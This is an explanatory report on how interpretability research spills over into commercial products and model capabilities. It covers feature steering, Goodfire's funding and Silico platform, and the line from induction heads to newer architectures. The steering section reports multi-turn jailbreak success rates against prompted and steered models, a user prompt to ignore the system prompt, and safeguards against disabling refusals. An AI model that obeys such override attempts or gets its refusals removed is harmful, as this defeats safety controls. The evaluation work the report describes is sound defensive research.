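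Poor labels explain part of the result. The features came with automatically generated labels, which Wu and colleagues say often pick out particular words and miss broader ideas. A feature with the wrong label will fail the test even if it steers perfectly towards something else. The researchers tried to correct for this by using examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where guessing scores 0.5, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

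The Eiffel Tower Llama avoided the labelling problem by steering a feature that clearly responded to the tower, but prompting still scored much higher. On 400 instructions, scored much as in AxBench, the steered model averaged 0.44, while an unsteered model told to mention the tower averaged 1.67. Clamping the feature instead of adding a fixed amount to it helped, as did discouraging the model from repeating itself. Steering eight features in four layers at once helped only marginally more.

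Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make the strongest defence of autoencoders so far in *Steering LLMs?*, which returned to Gemma 2 9B with better feature labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". For each feature, they looked for a tag whose posts often activated it, while posts without the tag usually didn't. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum, clamped the features and scored the results on AxBench.

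For several forums, the scores came close to LoRA's in the original test. Features chosen this way mostly steered towards their labels, even when the researchers removed a step that screened features for influence on the model's output. This suggests that AxBench underestimated what autoencoder features can do.

This result is weaker evidence of what a customer could do with the features, because the method searches for features and topics that fit well together, while a customer starts with a topic and needs a feature to match. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, so some of the improvement may come from easier concepts. Prompting still scored higher than steering overall. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in production than in research.

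They think prompting works well because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. A prompted model can also place a concept where it fits. If told to mention baseball, it can finish explaining a recipe and then compare the timing to a batter's swing, while steering pushes the model toward baseball at every token. A prompt takes minutes to write, anyone can read and correct it, and it works on closed models whose activations customers can't access. In small preliminary tests on Claude, Anthropic found that prompting was about as sensitive and specific as feature steering on political questions.

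None of these comparisons used a leading model from 2026. Even Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments used a model from 2024, because researchers need a model with open parameters and a ready-made autoencoder.

### Where steering has an edge

Steering can take less compute than prompting. The model has to process a system prompt with each request, whereas adding a fixed vector takes one small sum per token. The saving is slight for a short instruction, and clamping an autoencoder feature reduces it because the encoder has to run as well. Training the autoencoder also takes compute. But a business with hundreds of customers could store a short vector for each one. This is harder with LoRA, since switching between many sets of added parameters slows the model down.

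Newer training methods have also made steering more effective. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced one called RePS. It starts from pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts the steering so that the model prefers the answer with the concept when steering is on. To suppress the concept, it removes the direction *w* from the activations *h*, and training then favours the ordinary answer:

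new *h* = *h* − (max(0, *h*·*w*) ÷ ‖*w*‖²) × *w*

Here *h*·*w* measures how strongly the concept is present. If *w* is the "cat" direction (1, 0), then the activation (1.4, −0.8) becomes (0, −0.8), and activations with no "cat" component don't change. Earlier preference-training methods kept the steered model close to the original. RePS drops this restriction because people often want steering to produce behaviour the original model would almost never show, such as mentioning a bridge in an answer about programming.

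On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS outperformed steering methods trained in the usual way and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. Like ReFT-r1, it learns from examples of a concept chosen in advance and needs no autoencoder, so its success supports steering in general but weakens the case for selling a dictionary of features.

The more distinctive benefit of steering is that it resists users who try to override a model's instructions. A user can tell the model to ignore its system prompt, but has no equally direct way to cancel a change to its activations. When Wu and colleagues used RePS to stop a model from discussing a subject, the steering withstood prompt attacks that defeated written instructions.

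The results of the refusal experiments were more mixed. On average, the system prompt held up slightly better than steering against attacks that built up over several turns, but the results varied by topic. The attacks got Molotov cocktail instructions out of the prompted model 96.6% of the time and out of the model steered at 12 only 45.5% of the time. For malware, they succeeded 7.8% of the time against the prompt and 40.4% against steering. A developer worried about both topics has reason to test the two defences together, with steering switched on only for suspicious requests so that it doesn't degrade the model's answers to other requests.

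## Which companies sell interpretability, and who pays for them?

Investors backed Goodfire, the start-up behind Ember, despite disappointing tests of feature steering. It raised $207 million between August 2024 and February 2026, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it that summer for more than $5 billion. Judging by the little Goodfire has disclosed about what its customers pay, it probably earns more from a few large contracts than from selling software.

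### Three funding rounds

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. Ho, the chief executive, had founded RippleMatch, a recruiting start-up, and Balsam, the chief technology officer, had been its founding engineer. McGrath, the chief scientist, had started the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Goodfire has since announced three rounds of investment.

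| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Juniper Ventures |
| 17 April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, Lightspeed, B Capital |
| 5 February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | B Capital | Salesforce Ventures, DFJ Growth, Eric Schmidt |

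Goodfire announced a valuation only with the last round, when it put the company's worth at $1.25 billion.

Goodfire's sales pitch changed with each funding round. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, wrote that editing models' internals could reduce the need for expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. The claim about prompting looks optimistic now that prompting has beaten steering in most tests. The Series A pitch centred on Ember. By the Series B, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* described a "model design environment" that customers could use to shape what a model learns and how it behaves, or to extract scientific knowledge from models that outperform human experts. As evidence for the first use, the company cited a project that had halved a language model's false statements.

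Yanda Erlich of B Capital, which led that round, used to be an executive at Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking the training of models. In a press release reproduced in SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), he recalled thousands of teams there that could monitor their models but couldn't understand why the models behaved as they did. This is a reasonable argument that developers want such explanations, but it doesn't show that they will pay for the ones available today.

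Anthropic's investment in the Series A was its first in another start-up, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*, which cited the technology news site The Information. The Information later put the investment at $1 million, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site, which would be 2% of the round. Anthropic's name probably helped Goodfire more than its money did. In Goodfire's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning neural networks into systems that people can understand and steer.

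Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Deng described that purpose as advancing the understanding of advanced AI, and listed reducing catastrophic risks among the company's aims. Goodfire's founders presented selling tools as a way to make AI safer, so they would not regard their sales as a side effect. The commercial spillover comes from the earlier research whose methods and people they took up. McGrath brought experience from DeepMind, and Goodfire says that its researchers pioneered sparse autoencoders for finding features and wrote three of the field's most-cited papers. This is good evidence that the company grew out of earlier research, but much weaker evidence that nobody would have started such a company without safety funding.

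### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published on 16 November 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A senior OpenAI executive proposed either an acquisition for more than $5 billion or some other commercial arrangement, according to IT之家's summary of the report. The claim comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks.

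OpenAI did not end up acquiring Goodfire, whose managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. Ownership by OpenAI would have made that difficult, because developers have to give Goodfire access to the inside of their models, and few would give it to a rival's subsidiary. The two companies instead agreed to place Goodfire researchers inside OpenAI.

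Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In October 2026, Cammarata published an argument that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in large modern models have one central job. If he is right, models would be much easier to interpret. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one central job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

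Several OpenAI employees greeted this finding as a historic moment for the science of AI. Interpretability researchers were calmer. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, judged the paper a solid contribution but overstated in some ways, and warned that the widely discussed jump from 1.7% to 90% interpretable neurons was not a like-for-like comparison. If the claim holds up, engineers could often interpret a model's own neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire's services would then be cheaper to provide, but also easier for competitors to copy because the finding is public.

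### What the prices show

A start-up's valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for a small share of it. Goodfire's Series B investors paid $150 million for about 12% of the company, assuming the $1.25 billion valuation includes their investment, as such figures usually do.

The price reflects what they hope the company will become. Suppose an investor thinks that Goodfire has a 95% chance of ending up worthless and a 5% chance of being worth $25 billion. The average of those outcomes is

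0.95 × $0 + 0.05 × $25 billion = $1.25 billion

Real investors also want a return for waiting and for bearing the risk, so they would need somewhat better odds. But the example shows that investors can value a company at more than a billion dollars while believing it will probably fail. The company doesn't need large sales or a product that already works well.

OpenAI's reported figure is weaker evidence than the Series B because nobody paid it. It was more than four times the valuation from only months earlier, in February, and sales may not have grown nearly as fast. A large AI developer might pay a premium to hire a whole team, solve an urgent problem of its own or keep a supplier away from its rivals. These would all be sensible business reasons, even without evidence that Goodfire's tools had made a model safer.

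Goodfire gave no revenue figure in any of its three funding announcements. Balsam's comments about the company's current product are the closest thing to one.

### From steering to Silico

Goodfire now sells Silico, a research platform in which AI agents study other AI models. The customer sets a research goal, such as finding out why a model makes a certain mistake. The agents then plan experiments, run them across many computers, monitor them and return results the customer can inspect. Their tools include probes, sparse autoencoders, causal tests and methods for tracing behaviour back to training data, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

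In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam gave an example of the debugging Goodfire has in mind. When users asked whether someone who had had four drinks at a party should drive everyone home because the others had had eight, language models consistently answered yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the error to a single neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer, and Balsam says it had no other effects.

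That fix was a form of steering, but Balsam no longer considers steering a solution. He calls it "cheating" because it proves that a mechanism matters without producing a model in which the mechanism works properly. People using Ember had found that weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced gibberish. Balsam's explanation is that sparse autoencoders treat each feature as a single direction, while models seem to store some groups of related concepts along a curve.

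His example is the days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Friday four steps from Monday. A steering vector from Monday to Friday follows the straight line between them. Halfway along, the activations are only 0.22 from the centre, where there is no day. Such activations rarely if ever occurred in training, so the later layers can't process them sensibly. Moving around the edge of the circle avoids this.

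Goodfire's newer tools, which it calls block-sparse featurizers, describe each feature with a few numbers instead of one, so they can capture circles and other curved shapes. Balsam says following such shapes has let the company control properties that are otherwise hard to steer, including the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein. It's less clear how much the explanation helps with a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no obvious curve to follow.

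Silico started as a tool for Goodfire's own researchers. Balsam argues that interpretability suits AI agents because much of the work is forming a hypothesis about some neurons, testing it and trying again, on systems too complex for one person to hold in mind. He says Silico offers customers several things that an ordinary coding agent doesn't. It can handle models with more than a trillion parameters, which few organisations have the infrastructure to study. Goodfire's researchers also wrote its instructions by hand, and users tell the company that it chooses better experiments as a result. Balsam admits that Goodfire hasn't measured this advantage yet.

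A Goodfire subscription costs $1,000 a month. It includes enough credits for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, and users can also spend them on computing time. Customers who connect their own computers pay nothing extra for computing. At launch, Goodfire offered two months at half price and planned grants for researchers in AI safety and the life sciences. Unlike the interview, the podcast's introduction describes the $1,000 as a per-seat price for enterprise customers (The Cognitive Revolution). The research firm Verdantix lists a downloadable version for individual researchers and an enterprise version that runs on a customer's own systems, plus some consulting.

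Balsam said that Goodfire was "not currently making significant money at this price", because long experiments use a lot of computing power. He hopes to lower the price as the agents become more efficient. Silico's agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of each subscription presumably goes to Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire, and OpenAI, which considered buying it.

Goodfire earns larger sums from contracts in which its researchers work directly with a customer. These can cost a million dollars or more, and a million-dollar contract brings in as much as 83 year-long Silico subscriptions. A thousand subscribers at full price would bring in $12 million a year before costs, which would be respectable for a young software company but small beside Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation. To justify that valuation, the company would need many more subscribers, many more large contracts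 or a new source of income.

The two businesses could also compete with each other. If Silico becomes good enough to do research unaided, customers will have less reason to hire Goodfire's staff. Balsam expects to keep both because he thinks more capable agents will still need skilled people to direct them, and that his colleagues are the most skilled in the world at this kind of research. He also says that Goodfire publishes nearly all its research. Rivals could therefore copy many of its methods, so the main things customers can't get elsewhere are Goodfire's staff, infrastructure and know-how.

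### What customers want from it

The named users of Silico are mostly people who build or run models. Baseten is using it to study how to shrink the working memory that a language model keeps during a conversation, and Prime Intellect is using it to automate the later stages of training. Another user edited a model's parameters to rescue a training run in which the model had begun every answer with the same token. Cameron Berg, an independent researcher, has used it to test whether models can tell when someone has inserted a concept into their activations. He found that they apparently can't detect the insertion, although they can accurately name the concept.

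Goodfire openly promises customers more capable models. Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, includes the claim that "the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable". Goodfire also offers to check models for problems such as too little training, and offers ways to learn more from the same amount of data. A developer with no interest in safety can want all of this. Balsam hopes that Silico will speed up alignment research in particular, but the product speeds up other research on models too.

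Some of the work on language models reads activations without changing them. One of Goodfire's projects for the retailer Rakuten put probes on sparse autoencoder features into production to detect personal information in text. This use is modest and probably commercially sound, since the customer can check the results against human-labelled examples.

A platform for altering models can also help someone remove a model's safeguards. Goodfire has added protections to Silico, including monitors that read activations and a language model that acts as a judge. Balsam says the difficulty is deciding when to apply them without obstructing legitimate research. He sees no harm in letting a researcher disable refusals in a model with 8 billion parameters, but considers it a different class of risk in a model with trillions of parameters and access to a computing cluster.

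### Reading models of biology

Prompting is an easy alternative to steering in a chatbot, but not in a model trained on DNA, because nobody can ask such a model in English what it has learned. The model may predict well for reasons that biologists don't know, and those reasons could be more valuable than the predictions. This gives interpretability a market in the life sciences that it lacks elsewhere.

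Goodfire traces the idea to research on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. McGrath co-wrote a paper in which researchers extracted chess concepts that were new to human players and taught them to a grandmaster. Such lessons are easy to test in chess, because a player can try them on new positions, but testing them in medicine takes longer.

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built Evo 2 to predict DNA sequences from all domains of life. Goodfire used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the model's activations, then looked for features that matched known biology. Some corresponded to coding sequences, the stretches of DNA that specify proteins. Others corresponded to the local shapes those proteins fold into, although Evo 2 was trained only on DNA. According to Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model*, the peer-reviewed journal *Nature* published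 the work.

A match with known biology is good evidence that the features are real, but biologists learn little from it because they already know the biology. Patrick Hsu, one of Arc's founders, said in Goodfire's Series A announcement that the tools had helped his institute extract "novel biological concepts", but he didn't name any there.

Goodfire's researchers later looked for the tree of life in Evo 2's activations. Species that share a recent ancestor have similar genomes, so representing how closely species are related might help a model predict genomes. Balsam says that the researchers found the tree, and that they recovered the periodic table from chemistry models in a similar way. Again, they could recognise these structures because scientists had already worked them out.

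The nearest thing to a medical product is a predictor that uses Evo 2's internal representations to estimate whether and how a genetic variant causes disease. Doctors often find variants whose effects nobody knows, so a reliable predictor would be useful to them. Goodfire has applied it to 4.2 million variants, and claims state-of-the-art accuracy with predictions that people can interpret. So far only the company has made the accuracy claim, but outsiders can measure the predictor's accuracy by testing it on variants whose effects are already known.

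Goodfire's boldest scientific claim concerns a model that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente, a health-care start-up, trained the model and worked with Goodfire to study it. Goodfire's researchers examined how the model reached its predictions and found that it relied mainly on the length of the fragments, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

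Cancer researchers have studied fragment length for years, but using it for Alzheimer's is new. The website's claim that existing scientific literature had no data on the diagnostic significance of fragment length is therefore too broad if taken literally. Goodfire describes the result as a new class of biomarkers and as "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data).

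Turning this finding into a blood test would take several more steps. Goodfire's method can show that the model relies on fragment length, but testing whether fragment length reliably differs between people with and without Alzheimer's requires samples that the model has never processed. Even a consistent difference might have a cause other than the disease. The way a laboratory stores and processes blood can change the lengths of the fragments it measures, so if one clinic supplied most of the patients and another most of the healthy volunteers, a model could learn to recognise the clinic. Age could also explain the difference, because Alzheimer's patients tend to be older than other people.

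Goodfire's funding announcement includes no accuracy figure for fragment length and no mention of independent replication, so the result is best treated as a promising hypothesis. It could still be valuable, because fragment length is simple to measure and other researchers can test the idea without access to Prima Mente's model. Interpretability would then have turned an opaque prediction into something a laboratory can check, which is what Goodfire is offering to sell.

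The same techniques can also reveal when a model relies on the wrong evidence. Goodfire has examined EchoJEPA, a model trained on ultrasound videos of the heart, to see which features reflect the heart's anatomy and motion. A hospital has reason to want such an inspection before it uses a model on patients, even if the inspection yields no new science.

It's hard to tell how much of this work brings in money. SiliconANGLE calls Prima Mente one of Goodfire's first customers, whereas Goodfire calls it a partner, along with Arc and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. A partner might pay a fee, share the proceeds of a discovery or contribute only its model and data. Goodfire also announced a partnership with Radical AI on new materials in July 2025 and a collaboration on genomic medicine that September (Goodfire). Such announcements show that organisations with their own expertise think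 the methods are worth trying, but not what anyone paid.

### Other companies and nonprofits

Goodfire has competitors that sell different products. Guide Labs designs language models to be interpretable from the start, instead of decoding them afterwards. Martian built its business on a router, which sends each request to the language model best suited to it. The company says it bases its predictions of which model will be best on its research into how models work internally. Commercial laboratories have also helped to develop interpretability methods, as well as profiting from them. Conjecture, a London company, published early results on sparse autoencoders in December 2022 but later turned to other work.

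The largest AI developers also do their own interpretability research, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have substantial teams. These developers could buy from Goodfire but don't need to. Balsam named Anthropic as one of the few other organisations able to study models with a trillion parameters.

Nonprofits do some of the same work. Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems, assembled the collection of strange chatbot answers that contained the question about the drinks. METR measures what AI systems can do and investigates how they behave. IT之家 reported that both joined OpenAI's programme for outside assessors alongside Goodfire. Neither nonprofit has investors who expect to profit from a sale, so their growth is weak evidence of interpretability's commercial value. A project involving a nonprofit can still be commercial, as Goodfire's work with the Arc Institute illustrates.

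### Amodei's case for a commercial advantage

In April 2025, the month Anthropic invested in Goodfire, Amodei published an essay called *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Most of it concerns safety. He argued that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to understand it, and that interpretability had to catch up before models became overwhelmingly powerful. He also made a commercial argument.

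Some businesses can't use AI models because nobody can explain the models' decisions. Amodei's example was mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to give reasons. In other settings, a few mistakes could be so harmful that companies won't deploy a model without better limits on how it can go wrong. A developer that could explain its models could sell to these customers when its rivals could not. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain this advantage, and he advised competitors who didn't like the idea to invest more in interpretability.

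He was using the prospect of profit to attract money for research that he wanted for safety reasons. If this works, companies will pay for research that donors would otherwise have to fund, and the commercial spillover will help improve safety.

How much commercial interpretability work helps safety research depends on how far customers and safety researchers need the same thing. A lender needs to explain individual decisions well enough to satisfy a regulator, and it might be able to do that with a simpler model or an older statistical method. A safety researcher may need to know whether a model is concealing its intentions, including in situations that nobody has tested. Better tools for reading activations could serve both, but a company could sell explanations to banks for years without making progress on detecting deception.

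Amodei was describing a plan, and the customers Goodfire has named most prominently suggest a somewhat different market. They include a retailer that wanted to find personal information, biologists who wanted to know what their models had learned, and companies that wanted to train or run models more efficiently.

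## Which capability advances can be traced to interpretability?

The best-documented case begins in 2021, when Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism called an induction head in small language models. Academics used the finding to design alternatives to attention that need less compute, and a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026 uses distantly related designs. The finding's influence on the early designs is easy to document, but by the 2026 model it is hard to separate from the influence of other research.

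### Induction heads

Transformers pass information between tokens through attention heads, and each layer has many of them. At each token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a second list, the key, from that token and every earlier one. The head turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average a third list, the value, from each of those tokens.

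An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If B followed A before and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. Suppose a story introduces "Ada Okafor" and later mentions "Ada", with each name counting as one token. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token into the next, so "Okafor" carries a record that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", the induction head matches that record and raises the probability of "Okafor". This also works with random tokens, so it doesn't depend on the model having memorized the phrase in training.

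*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers counted heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's prediction error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training, and in those with more than one layer, most of the ability appeared during a short period in which induction heads also formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement in in-context learning changed too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

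Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled the induction heads in three newer models and tested them on artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the models need induction heads to predict patterns like those in the test sequences, but it is not good evidence that the heads explain most of what large models do with ordinary text.

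Olsson and colleagues gave safety as a reason for the work. They hoped reverse-engineering models would help fix safety problems, and noted that in-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a long prompt. Any capability gain that came from the finding is therefore a spillover from safety research.

### How H3 used the finding

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this by carrying a fixed-size summary of the text, the state, from each token to the next:

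new state = *A* × old state + *B* × input

output = *C* × new state

Training sets the matrices *A*, *B* and *C*. By 2022, such models did well on audio but worse than transformers on text.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two tasks inspired by research on induction heads to find out why. In the induction head task, a model sees a special marker followed by a token, and must produce that token when the marker reappears at the end. In associative recall, it receives pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and must answer "2". Fu and colleagues tested two-layer models, including two earlier state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces.

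| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier designs struggled to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens far apart. They designed the H3 layer to do both:

output = Q × diagonal(shift(K) × V)

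The layer computes Q, K and V from its input, as attention does, and multiplies them entry by entry. "Shift" is a state-space model that remembers the last few inputs, and "diagonal" is one that can hold a number for the rest of the text. In a simplified case, part of the layer handles only the key "a":

| Step | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: 1 if the token is "a" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
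| K, shifted by one | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V: the number, if any | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted K × V | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal: running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q: 1 if the token is "a" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The shifted K lets through only the number that immediately follows "a". The running total stores that number, and Q releases it when "a" appears again.

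The team then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A transformer scored 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points and nearly matched the transformer. With two attention layers each, both designs beat the transformer, and H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank to 0.2 points. Gated State Spaces had failed the puzzles, so a little attention seems to supply most of what H3 was built to add. This matters for attribution because nearly all the models developers later released are hybrids of this kind.

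Hybrid H3 also did well at larger sizes. With 2.7 billion parameters, it had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A version with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens a second after a prompt of 1,536 tokens, while a similar transformer generated 520. At 125 million parameters, H3 without attention averaged 40.4% on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, compared with 53.9% for the hybrid.

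Fu and colleagues thank funders including the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and companies such as Google Cloud, but no safety donors. They credit the associative recall task to an earlier paper, published in 2016 by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They could have found a similar test without Anthropic, although Olsson and colleagues gave them a reason to think it mattered for language.

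### Hyena and the cost of long texts

Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3. Its design alternates long convolutions with gates. Each convolution adds up all the earlier inputs, with weights that depend on how far back each one is, and a gate multiplies the result by numbers computed from the current input. A small network generates the convolution's weights, so longer texts don't require more parameters. The team used harder forms of associative recall and other tasks grounded in mechanistic interpretability to choose among versions of the design. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena got 97.2% of the recall questions right, compared with 0.6% for H3.

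For a text of *N* tokens, the number of comparisons in attention grows as *N*², while the work in H3 and Hyena grows as *N* log *N*. The table shows this difference, without constant factors, next to the speed that Poli and colleagues measured relative to FlashAttention, a fast implementation of ordinary attention.

| Tokens | *N*² | *N* log₂ *N* | Ratio | Hyena's measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
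| 2,048 | 4.2 million | 22,528 | 186 | Slower |
| 8,192 | 67 million | 106,496 | 630 | 2 times as fast |
| 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 1.05 million | 4,096 | 100 times as fast |

The measured gains are far smaller than the ratios, partly because Hyena uses graphics chips less efficiently than FlashAttention. The break-even point was between 4,000 and 8,200 tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that newer designs gain an advantage at about 8,000 tokens, which suggests the break-even point hasn't moved much since.

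Poli and colleagues also reported that Hyena matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training compute on sequences of 2,000 tokens. At 355 million parameters, Hyena used 3.93 × 10¹⁹ operations and reached a perplexity of 9.2, while the transformer used 4.77 × 10¹⁹, about 21% more, and reached 9.1. These figures count operations, not running time, and Hyena ran more slowly at that length, so a developer training on short texts would have saved nothing.

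The recall puzzle was also too easy, because real text requires a model to look up many things at once. *Zoology* (2023) trained 17 language models and found that designs built from gates and convolutions still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Failures to recall something from earlier in the text explained 82% of the gap. A transformer with 70 million parameters handled these simultaneous lookups better than a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion. Adding sparse attention closed 97.4% of the perplexity gap. The induction head research had therefore correctly identified recall as the problem, but the most effective fix was to restore some attention.

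### From Mamba to Kimi K3

In H3, the matrices *A*, *B* and *C* are the same for every token, so whether the layer stores a token can't depend on the token's content. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made *B*, *C* and the rate at which the state changes depend on the current token. They motivated this change with the induction head task and selective copying, in which a model must copy some tokens and ignore others scattered among them. They also adapted Mamba's basic block from H3's. The resulting design scales in proportion to *N*, and their model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size while generating text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

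Nvidia builds its Nemotron models mainly from Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives efficiency as the reason. During generation, an attention layer stores the keys and values of every earlier token in a KV cache that grows with the text, whereas a Mamba-2 layer keeps a state of constant size. Nvidia retained a few attention layers because they can pass information accurately between any two tokens. The largest version in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest H3 model. Nvidia again combined Mamba-2 with attention in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

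Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, took a less direct route. Its Kimi Delta Attention keeps a matrix *W* that works as a memory. Given a key, *W* returns the value stored under it. For each new token with key *k* and value *v*, the layer first fades the memory, then looks up what it already holds under that key and corrects it:

faded *W* = *W* × *D*

new *W* = faded *W* + β × (*v* − faded *W* × *k*) × *k*

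*D* sets how much of each part of the memory to keep, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the memory *W* is (3, 4), with 3 stored under the key (1, 0) and 4 under (0, 1). If *D* keeps all of the first number and half of the second, the memory becomes (3, 2). If a token then arrives with key (1, 0) and value 5, and β is 1, the layer reads 3 under that key, adds the difference of 2, and ends with (5, 2). Adding the new value without subtracting the old one would have left 8 under the first key, which matches neither the earlier token's value of 3 nor the new token's value of 5.

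This mechanism implements associative recall. But its correction step, known as the delta rule, dates from 1960, and researchers applied it to this kind of attention in early 2021, before Anthropic's work on induction heads. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention is a finer-grained version of Gated DeltaNet, which uses one fading rate for the whole memory. The Gated DeltaNet paper presents that design as an improvement on Mamba-2. *Kimi K3*, from the French trade site LeMagIT, also describes Moonshot's design as inspired by Mamba, though it keeps the queries, keys and values of a transformer.

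Kimi announced its K3 model in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, 24 of the model's layers use a form of full attention (every fourth layer up to the 92nd, plus the 93rd), and the rest use Kimi Delta Attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has a similar pattern, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer.

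These models do not use H3's combination of a shift and a running total. Hyena's design is still used in biology, through its descendant StripedHyena 2. That is the architecture of Evo 2, the DNA model that Goodfire examined, which has up to 40 billion parameters. The design suits DNA because genomes are extremely long.

Researchers also still use the puzzles. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) used H3's induction head task to compare gates that depend on the current input with gates that depend on the state. It proves that, in a simplified setting, state-dependent gates can solve versions of the task that input-dependent gates can't. In experiments, gates that used both did better still. The experiments used a state of only eight numbers, so, like H3's first results, they suggest only that the idea is worth trying.

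### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, because its value vector adds little to the output. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues at MIT, Meta and other institutions named such tokens attention sinks.

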